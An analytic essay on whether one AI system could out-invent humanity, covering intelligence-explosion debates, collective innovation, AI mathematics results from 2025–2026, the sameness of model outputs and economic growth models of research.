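The best-known argument that a single machine could out-invent all of humanity comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any man, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that people would never need to invent anything else. If inventors depend heavily on one another, however, a single machine might not be able to out-invent humanity.

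Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but a whole industry designs computers. If we measure research effort as Jones does, a machine that did the work of ten engineers would add only 0.1 per cent to a field of 10,000. Good's conclusion therefore requires either a machine with ideas that no number of ordinary engineers would reach, or a great many machines.

### What counts as a single AI

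"A single AI" can mean one running copy of a model, with its own train of thought; one model running as thousands or millions of copies; or one organisation of AI systems, perhaps built on different models, that pursue common aims.

A single copy of an AI model is the closest equivalent to a lone genius. How much many copies can invent together depends largely on how differently they behave. In Price's analogy, 1,000 copies reaching at random for 1,000 apples would find about 632 of them, but they would find only one if they all reached for the same apple. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they make random choices and can receive different instructions. An organisation of varied AI systems that learn from one another is a collective brain whose members are AIs instead of people.

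Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been the most persistent defender of the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, so arguments against a lone mind miss part of his position.

### One insight or many shared pieces

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, possibly within weeks. Hanson expected AI to advance through many contributions that spread between projects.

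Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, used a thought experiment to show how strong the feedback could be. Suppose that computers double in speed every 18 months, and that the researchers who improve them are themselves programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. The total approaches 36 months, however many doublings we add. If y is the time that the researchers experience and t is calendar time, then in suitable units

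dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y becomes infinite at the finite date C. Yudkowsky did not think this would literally happen, since physical limits would intervene.

Hanson objected that the model leaves out what even the simplest growth models include. One important omission is that research gets harder. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the last, every doubling would take 18 months and nothing would speed up. But by Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of chip density needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. All the doublings together would then take about 42 months, so rising difficulty at that rate would delay the explosion but not prevent it. However, the example assumes that an entire population of researchers speeds up, along with their factories and customers, so it gives little support to the idea that a single mind could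 out-invent humanity.

Yudkowsky also expected one project to win because, he argued, AI systems with different designs could not easily trade what they had learned. Each would represent even a simple concept like an apple in its own way, so it would be simpler for each to relearn everything from examples. Hanson replied that commercial software makers work hard to match standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements. He also thought that any capable AI would have to inherit a vast amount of human knowledge.

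Hanson restated his case in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias. He thought the dispute was about how large the undiscovered insights into thinking were. If one were powerful enough, the team that found it might find the next before everyone else combined. But studies of innovation suggest that most value comes from many small improvements. Hanson added that the speed of computers and the ease of copying software would help every competing AI team. One AI would therefore have to out-invent a world that also had AI, which is much harder than out-inventing people without it.

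Later events favour Hanson on knowledge, since developers train language models on an enormous quantity of human writing. The record on insight is mixed. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most of these models, was a compact idea of the type Yudkowsky expected, but its inventors published it and their rivals adopted it. The need for human knowledge also places little limit on a finished model, because a company that has trained one on the writing of millions of people can use what the model learned without consulting them again.

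### Whether intelligence belongs to civilization

François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, used the collective view to argue directly against Good in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes it at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet held that human intelligence lies mostly in civilization, with its books, tools and institutions, and that a brain raised outside it achieves little. He also held that people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve proportionally more problems. He argued that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI, working alone, will be no more able to build something smarter than itself than an individual human is.

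In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other means. Chollet is right that human power depends heavily on techne. But an AI connected to the internet could use much of the techne that people have already built, unlike a child raised in the jungle.

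Yudkowsky replied that people differ too little from one another to show what a very different mind could do. He argued that we cannot infer whether people can build a rocket from the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build one. His best example was Go, in which players learn from masters and from a large record of past games. Even the most talented person could not reinvent this knowledge alone and beat a professional. Yet in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after three days of self-play, without studying any human games.

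This refutes the claim that one system can never go further than humanity on a problem to which people have devoted great effort. But Go is an unusually favourable case because the program has the exact rules, a practice game takes almost no resources, and the winner is always clear. A new drug requires months or years of trials, which self-play cannot replace.

Yudkowsky's other example is the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, because people can exchange ideas only through speech and writing. But the World Team played far better than its best members could have alone, so the game is also evidence for collective ability. Kasparov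 was also apparently reading the team's online discussions, which Yudkowsky admits weakens his evidence substantially.

### The argument from human biological limits

Culture became central again after 2021, when Yudkowsky debated the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents their dispute as a successor to Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson. Christiano argued that before anyone trains a really powerful AI, someone else will train a slightly weaker one, so the change should be gradual. Yudkowsky answered that evolution produced *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, before us.

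Some readers objected that modern humans pulled ahead mainly because our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge through culture, not because they had better brains, and that a species can cross that threshold only once. They argued that an AI that accumulated knowledge somewhat faster than people would join the human economy, like a brilliant professor whom employers could copy. Hanson had made a related argument in 2011, that chimpanzees fell behind because they could not copy what humans learned, whereas competitors of the first farmers and the first industrial nations made large gains by copying them.

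The strongest reply is that culture did make humans powerful, but largely by helping them cope with limits that an AI need not share. People die, so knowledge survives only if each generation spends years relearning it. They forget, and their lives are short, so they specialise, and the parts of an invention end up in different heads. They speak slowly, so even close colleagues share only a fraction of what they know. Nobody can copy an expert, so the best person for a hundred problems can work on only a few of them. An AI can learn from every field, and its developers can store it without loss, run it indefinitely, and make as many copies as there are computers to hold them. In principle, they could also take a copy that is halfway through a problem, duplicate it a hundred times, and have each duplicate try a different continuation.

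In Henrich's equation for cultural evolution, duplicating an AI model reduces α, the typical shortfall in copying, to zero, so there is no critical population and skills do not decay. One AI could also read the work of both professions that separately held the ideas needed for the maser. In a 2025 interview with Henrich on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that such AIs might regard us much as we regard the people cut off in Tasmania.

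Current systems have these advantages only in part. A language model's weights generally do not change while it works, so other copies learn what one copy discovers only if they receive its notes or developers retrain the model.

Besides remembering and communicating, the members of a population make separate attempts, notice different things and meet by chance. Henrich told Patel that many innovations began as copying mistakes, and that wars, epidemics and other shocks supply new information. He worried that a population of AIs might be too uniform and copy too faithfully. Patel replied that developers could try many variants on purpose, and Henrich agreed that this might work, though he said he had no strong opinions about it. Exact copying makes such experiments safer, because the original survives if a variant fails. But the variants must differ in ways that lead to different useful ideas,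 which the ability to copy a model does not guarantee.

### Waiting for experiments

More thinking does not always produce more knowledge. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his 2013 paper that doubling the speed of astronomers' thoughts might only make them twice as frustrated about limited telescope time. Mathematicians, he notes, depend almost entirely on thought. He argues that most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night so people can sleep. If equipment were the scarce resource, laboratories would run it all the time, as they do with particle accelerators.

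The argument is good evidence about what limits research now. Once thinking was no longer scarce, however, equipment would run day and night and could soon become the main constraint. Yudkowsky compares such delays to those in Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, where a small share of slow steps controlled the speed of the whole process. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but about 0.6 per cent of them emerged late, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. Without those late neutrons, a reaction with the same growth factor would have doubled every tenth of a second.

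He expected an AI to escape these delays quickly if it could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, because molecular nanotechnology would then probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This is only a partial test, because AlphaFold cannot plan how to use its own results. But AlphaFold did depend on the laboratory work of thousands of people, whose protein structures it was trained on through the Protein Data Bank.

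### A plural explosion and collective stupidity

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single vast mind. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions, such as those that followed language and writing, created new social units and left individual brains largely unchanged. They expect the next one also to be "plural, social", with billions of people working among even more AI agents. Their main evidence from AI is that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different perspectives as they work. The models developed this behavior when developers rewarded them only for correct answers, and strengthening it improved their accuracy.

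This is evidence that varied perspectives help reasoning, but it may also weaken the case for plurality. If one model can stage the debate internally, it can do alone what used to require several people. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy a subtask and recombine the results. Whether this is one AI or many depends on whether we count models or copies. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl regards corporations, democracies and religions as existing superintelligences. By that standard, an organisation of AI systems would be one too.

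The network scientist Petter Holme (2026) answered Evans and colleagues the same month in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and suggests that the two may now roughly cancel out, which would leave people and AI agents alike unable to get much further. As evidence he cites the diminishing returns to academic research. But returns could diminish because the remaining problems are harder, and a single mind would then face them too. Groups can also become less foolish. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". More generally, Holme advises people to stop arguing from analogies with human society. That advice counts equally against those who expect AI societies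 to flourish and those who expect a single AI to fail.

### From collective innovation to the limits of one AI

Even if human innovation is collective, we can conclude that no single AI could match humanity only if we also assume that the reasons people need one another apply to AI, that one AI could not meet those needs internally, and that greater ability could not make up for whatever it lacked. How plausible these assumptions are depends on what "a single AI" means.

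| Obstacle | One copy | One model, many copies | One organisation of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Serious | Minor, with enough computers | Minor, with enough computers |
| Everyone thinks alike | Serious | Serious unless copies differ | Minor if its models differ |
| Members coordinate badly | None | Moderate | Serious |
| Experiments are slow | Serious | Serious | Depends on its laboratories |
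| Rivals share ideas and also have AI | Serious | Serious | Serious unless it controls most AI |

Chollet's argument is strongest against a single copy of an AI, but even there it is not conclusive. In Henrich's equation, greater variation in what learners produce can make up for a smaller population. The equation neither rules out nor supports the possibility of a single mind inventive enough to match a very large population.

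Some objections to the idea that one model with many copies could out-invent humanity are based on teaching, memory and communication. The argument from biological limits removes most of these, but the model would still need variety and experiments. The collective view offers hardly any objection in principle to an organisation of AI systems, because the organisation could have the size, contact and diversity that favour innovation on this view. Its difficulties would be those of any large organisation, including members who develop aims of their own.

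Hanson's point about rivals applies to all three meanings. It is about whether one AI could outdo everyone else, so it gives no reason to expect people without AI to keep up.

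## What AI systems have discovered and how alike their ideas are, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, AI systems have produced results that people can examine directly, so those debating a superhuman inventor no longer have to rely on analogies with chess teams or chimpanzees. Most of these results are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. A result's value as evidence about invention depends on whether it was new, whether the system reached it independently, and whether anyone else had it too.

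### Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online list of the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

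These solutions were useful to find but not new, because each paper already contained a whole answer. Finding them involved no recombination, unlike Swanson's work, which joined two findings about fish oil and blood that nobody had put together.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a new result on a problem posed by Erdős, who had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than those based on a square grid, which mathematicians had long believed were essentially the best possible. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof.

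Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. At the request of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, Bloom chose the 68 problems he considered most significant and difficult from the 652 still open on his list. Five models could try each problem once, spending up to $300 and working for no more than 72 hours. They had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

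The models could not have learned the answers in training, because nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems when it ended. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, which gave them plenty of older ideas to combine.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying how the agent worked. These show how much repeated attempts by one model add:

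| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Others | 0 of 172 | – |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official test, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those 14 successes would have covered about 13 different problems instead of five.

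More copies would help with a problem like 548. If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, ten attempts will almost certainly include one. Astra's average chance per attempt on the problems it never solved was probably below 2 per cent, since a higher rate would very likely have produced at least one success in 172 attempts. We can't tell from these numbers whether the copies failed because they all tried the same approaches or because the problems were too hard. Human mathematicians would also solve some problems repeatedly and others never.

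By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a release of proofs by a stronger OpenAI model. The stronger model therefore seems to have achieved more than a weaker one did through repeated attempts, although OpenAI may also have tried these problems many times.

### Whether the systems worked independently

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by Astra, a model it had not yet released, and said that no one had made progress on the main result in any of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The results could still be new, since an old idea may solve a new problem. But without proper citations, the model's contribution looked larger than it was. A language model keeps no record of which papers an idea came from, so it can easily present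 a borrowed step as its own.

One of the ten results concerned sofic groups, which are algebraic structures that can be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets. Astra proved that some groups are not sofic. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a commentator who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved the same thing in ordinary chat sessions. If so, Astra may not have been needed for this result, but the later proofs are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because anyone who put the question to Sol or Fable after the announcement knew that it had an answer and which answer to aim for. The laser teams of 1960 had a similar advantage after Schawlow and Townes published their theory.

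Independence is harder to judge for work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, at a cost of millions of dollars. OpenAI began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems.

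The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had been doing closely related work. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of the direction of their work and whether private material from its coding tool had played a role. OpenAI denied accessing their data while it pursued the proof. It said anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different.

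Even by its own account, OpenAI began its effort because of the rumours. A company with spare computing power could try to finish before the rival result appeared, so the rumours encouraged competition, whereas Brannigan and Wanner had assumed that news of a discovery discourages others. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warned that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising directions. If they do, AI could reduce the contact between people on which much human invention seems to depend.

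The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 raises a similar question. Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover it. A Copenhagen group replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If Claude's work drew on what the group had told it, the discovery was joint or the group's own, and does not count as a multiple. Settling this would require knowing what the group shared, when, and whether that information reached the sessions in which Claude did the work.

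Historians could ask whether Darwin and Wallace had read the same books. If an idea came from a model that millions of people use, they would also have to ask what those people had typed into it.

A test called First Proof avoided most of this difficulty. Mathematicians set ten problems that they had already solved but kept their solutions private, so a correct proof by an AI would be an independent rediscovery of a human result. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. The rules excluded human mathematical help, but experts gave OpenAI's models feedback during the work, so the submissions do not show what the models could do alone.

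### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved, if the proofs are right, and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover about 6 per cent of them, though OpenAI published only the results it judged significant.

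The first error to emerge was a sign mistake in one manuscript, which also invalidated two that depended on it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and revised 14 others. People had not read all the manuscripts, so the small number of errors found is not strong evidence of their accuracy. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof.

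About 42 per cent of the main results have complete Lean proofs, which makes logical errors very unlikely. Someone still has to check that each Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the collection. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of the Navier–Stokes proof, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean version does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, which would mean that its agents did not all take the same approach.

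Specialists offer the best available judgement of results without a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of these results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell which types of problem it solves, just as patents don't record which combinations inventors tried and abandoned.

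The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region near the edge of the strip around that line, and the region narrowed with height. The model's 199-page manuscript gives a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of the result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended claim, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

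This result is also good evidence for the recombination claim. Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript introduces a new sieve, a technique for studying primes, but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Experts had access to both methods, as physicists and engineers had access to the two parts of the maser, but had not combined them in this way. A single AI system may therefore be able to make valuable combinations using only ideas from one well-studied field.

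It is less certain how much of this work came from single agents working alone. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. That is close to Epoch AI's budget and rules out thousands of agents per result. However, the zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, and Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model.

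If the claim is right, one copy of the model can do in hours what communities of mathematicians had failed to do in decades, though it learned its methods from those communities. Some manuscripts also build on others in the release. One claims that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. The model's work is therefore cumulative, which makes it more powerful but also lets an error in one manuscript spread to others.

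Whether other systems could have produced the same results is mostly unknown. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a user's claim that agents running on released models had already solved some of the problems, but nobody seems to have verified it. Systems are likely to overlap anyway, because laboratories choose targets from the same lists of famous problems. In August, for example, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* mentioned that Claude had improved a longstanding bound on the zeta function. Such overlap is better evidence of which problems people value than of how alike the systems think.

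### Research without a proof checker

Outside mathematics, an AI may complete every step of a research project without discovering anything that specialists accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

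Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not repeat the authors' answers. But two projects are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. The contrast with mathematics is still informative, because an agent can use a proof checker to find out when a proof has failed, whereas an agent doing open-ended research has to judge for itself whether an experiment answers the question.

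### How alike the ideas are

*Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, measured how much AI systems repeat themselves and one another. The researchers gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. A program converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between lists, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

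Answers from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river or a weaver. An organisation that combines models from several companies may therefore get less varied answers than it would expect from the number of models.

Research ideas are a better test than metaphors, because a metaphor needs only to be acceptable, which gives a model little reason to avoid the obvious choice. In the 2024 paper *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. Yet experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, so an idea can look original on its own even when the same model produces it repeatedly.

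This repetition is severe by the standard of Price's formula, which predicts that 4,000 random choices among 4,000 ideas would yield about 2,500 different ones. To yield only 200, the choices would have to come from a pool of about 200 ideas, and another 4,000 choices would then add almost nothing. A real model favors some ideas over others, so some rarer ones would remain, but repeated attempts would find them slowly. The models of 2026 are much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may repeat themselves less.

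Better instructions can restore some of the variety. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, in the 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the sameness to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. They asked models for several answers instead of one, with an estimated probability for each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The result suggests that models can produce many more possibilities than they usually do, though the extra variety helps research only if it includes ideas that work.

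AI may also make human research more uniform. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and engagement between follow-up papers was 22 per cent lower.

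AI may not have caused all of the difference in output, because more productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. But quicker adoption would not explain why the range of topics narrowed. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards problems with plenty of data. Many of the tools in their study are older machine-learning programs that generate no ideas, so the narrowing comes at least partly from scientists' choice of problems. Language models that produce the same ideas could narrow the range further, while using a model on thousands of neglected problems could widen it.

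## Estimating the advantage of a superhuman AI over human researchers

Suppose a company runs a great many copies of one AI model, each at least as able as a good human researcher. Nobody has measured how much faster those copies could invent than people, but simple mathematical models show what the answer depends on. The inputs to the calculations are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

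### Running out of ideas and repeating them

In Price's model of 1,000 ideas, 1,000 researchers searching at random find 632 ideas, and 10,000 researchers find practically all 1,000. Ten times as many researchers therefore make only 1.6 times as many discoveries, until new ideas come into reach.

If each discovery brings one new idea into reach, the tree always has 1,000 apples and the larger team never does better than 1.6 times. If each discovery brings two, the larger team's advantage grows:

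| Round (illustrative) | Finds by 1,000 searchers | Finds by 10,000 searchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 748 | 1,986 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 817 | 3,662 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 886 | 7,017 | 7.9 |

So depletion is a lasting limit only if discoveries open up few others, and nobody knows how many a typical discovery opens up.

Some discoveries are also harder to reach than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick the low-hanging fruit. If a robot can reach only the lowest 300 apples, a million robots will still pick only 300. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from code that people had already improved dozens of times. AI agents have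 made only small contributions to that project so far.

Copies of one model may also keep having the same ideas, as language models have done in tests. Suppose half of all attempts fall on the same 50 ideas and the rest are spread evenly over the other 950. Then 1,000 searchers find about 439 ideas, compared with 632 if all attempts were spread evenly. With 10,000 searchers the number rises to 995, so extra copies can make up for moderate repetition. But if 95 per cent of attempts fall on the same 50 ideas, 10,000 copies find only 439, fewer than the 632 that 1,000 people find by searching independently.

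Greater intelligence does not necessarily make up for a lack of variety. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines an AI whose copies are each as clever as Einstein. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did, because the copies would all have the same biases. But he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since artificial neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

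### Waiting for experiments

Suppose 30 per cent of the time in a research project goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, and AI does everything else a thousand times as fast. The project then takes 0.3 + 0.7/1,000, or 0.3007, of its former time, which makes it about 3.3 times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only 3.33 times as fast. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

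A laboratory might do better by changing what it spends money on. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) models a research team that divides a fixed budget among many tasks. Progress depends on an average of the team's results on each task, with the weakest results counting most. If thinking takes 70 per cent of the budget and becomes a thousand times as productive, the team can move most of that money to experiments. If the average is the harmonic mean, which also underlies Amdahl's law, research becomes 9.6 times as fast, compared with 3.3 times if the budget split stays the same.

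This works only if money can buy faster experiments. A second microscope may shorten a queue, but a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however many hospitals take part.

Jones also asks what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some tasks but could not do others. He assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending and people for two-thirds. With the harmonic mean, his formula gives:

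| Tasks at which AI is infinitely good | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of those that people don't do now | 1.44 times |
| All of those that people don't do now | 2.25 times |
| Those and 25% of human research tasks | 4 times |
| Those and 50% of human research tasks | 9 times |
| Those and 90% of human research tasks | 225 times |

The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how far it surpasses people at any one of them. Jones concludes that a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software. The gain might be modest in drug development or particle physics.

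How much the weakest tasks hold back the rest is an empirical question. Ahmadpoor and Jones earlier studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that the harmonic mean was about right for the median field, though they compared people, not machines. Jones adds that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, similarly notes that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. These examples are good evidence that a tool for one task leaves the other tasks as bottlenecks, but weaker evidence about an AI that can do most of the other tasks too.

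### A millionfold jump in research effort

In Charles Jones's growth equation, with λ at 1 and β at 3, technology is eventually proportional to the cube root of research effort. A millionfold increase in effort, such as going from 10 million researchers to 10 trillion, would therefore eventually raise technology a hundredfold, equivalent to about 460 years of progress at 1 per cent a year. An AI that matched the research effort of all humanity would double the total and eventually raise technology by 26 per cent.

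The timing is harder to believe. If technology was growing by 1 per cent a year before the jump, the equation implies that after one year it would be 31 times the level it would have reached without the jump, and after ten years 64 times.

Trammell points out that models of this type assume technology can advance as fast as we like if enough researchers work on it. But no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test several improvements in turn. He proposes a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better simulators could raise it by letting engineers test many changes at the same time, and better ways of coordinating AI agents could raise it too. He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than this ceiling did, but that a sudden abundance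 of AI researchers could make the ceiling the tighter limit.

### What favours the AI

Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, because copies of a model can share their notes, code and records of experiments in full.

An AI can also draw on every field at once. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models how this might affect recombination. In the model, automating research tasks makes distant ideas easier to combine, and researchers always choose more distant combinations if the distance between two ideas doesn't affect how many new opportunities combining them opens up. More distant combinations may not be better, though, since the patent and citation studies found many breakthroughs among nearby ideas.

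Better judgement about what to try could help more. People who worked on the training project in METR's test said most of their time had gone on ideas that failed. A researcher who could recognise half the failures in advance would need fewer experiments as well as less thought. Experiments take 30 per cent of project time. If better judgement halved that time, thinking a thousand times faster would make research 6.6 times as fast instead of 3.3.

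### When progress feeds on itself

AI research has a further advantage, which is that its results can supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is K × A, where K depends on how many computers the company has. Putting this into the growth equation gives

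growth rate of A = c × (K × A)^λ × A^(−β) = c × K^λ × A^(λ − β)

With K fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is greater than β. We can write this condition as

r = λ / β > 1

On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort, so we can estimate r from history. If r is 1.5, doubling research effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. That gain supplies more than enough researchers to keep up with the rising difficulty of research.

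The table supposes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 3.4 years |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date unless something intervenes, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about researchers who run on their own chips.

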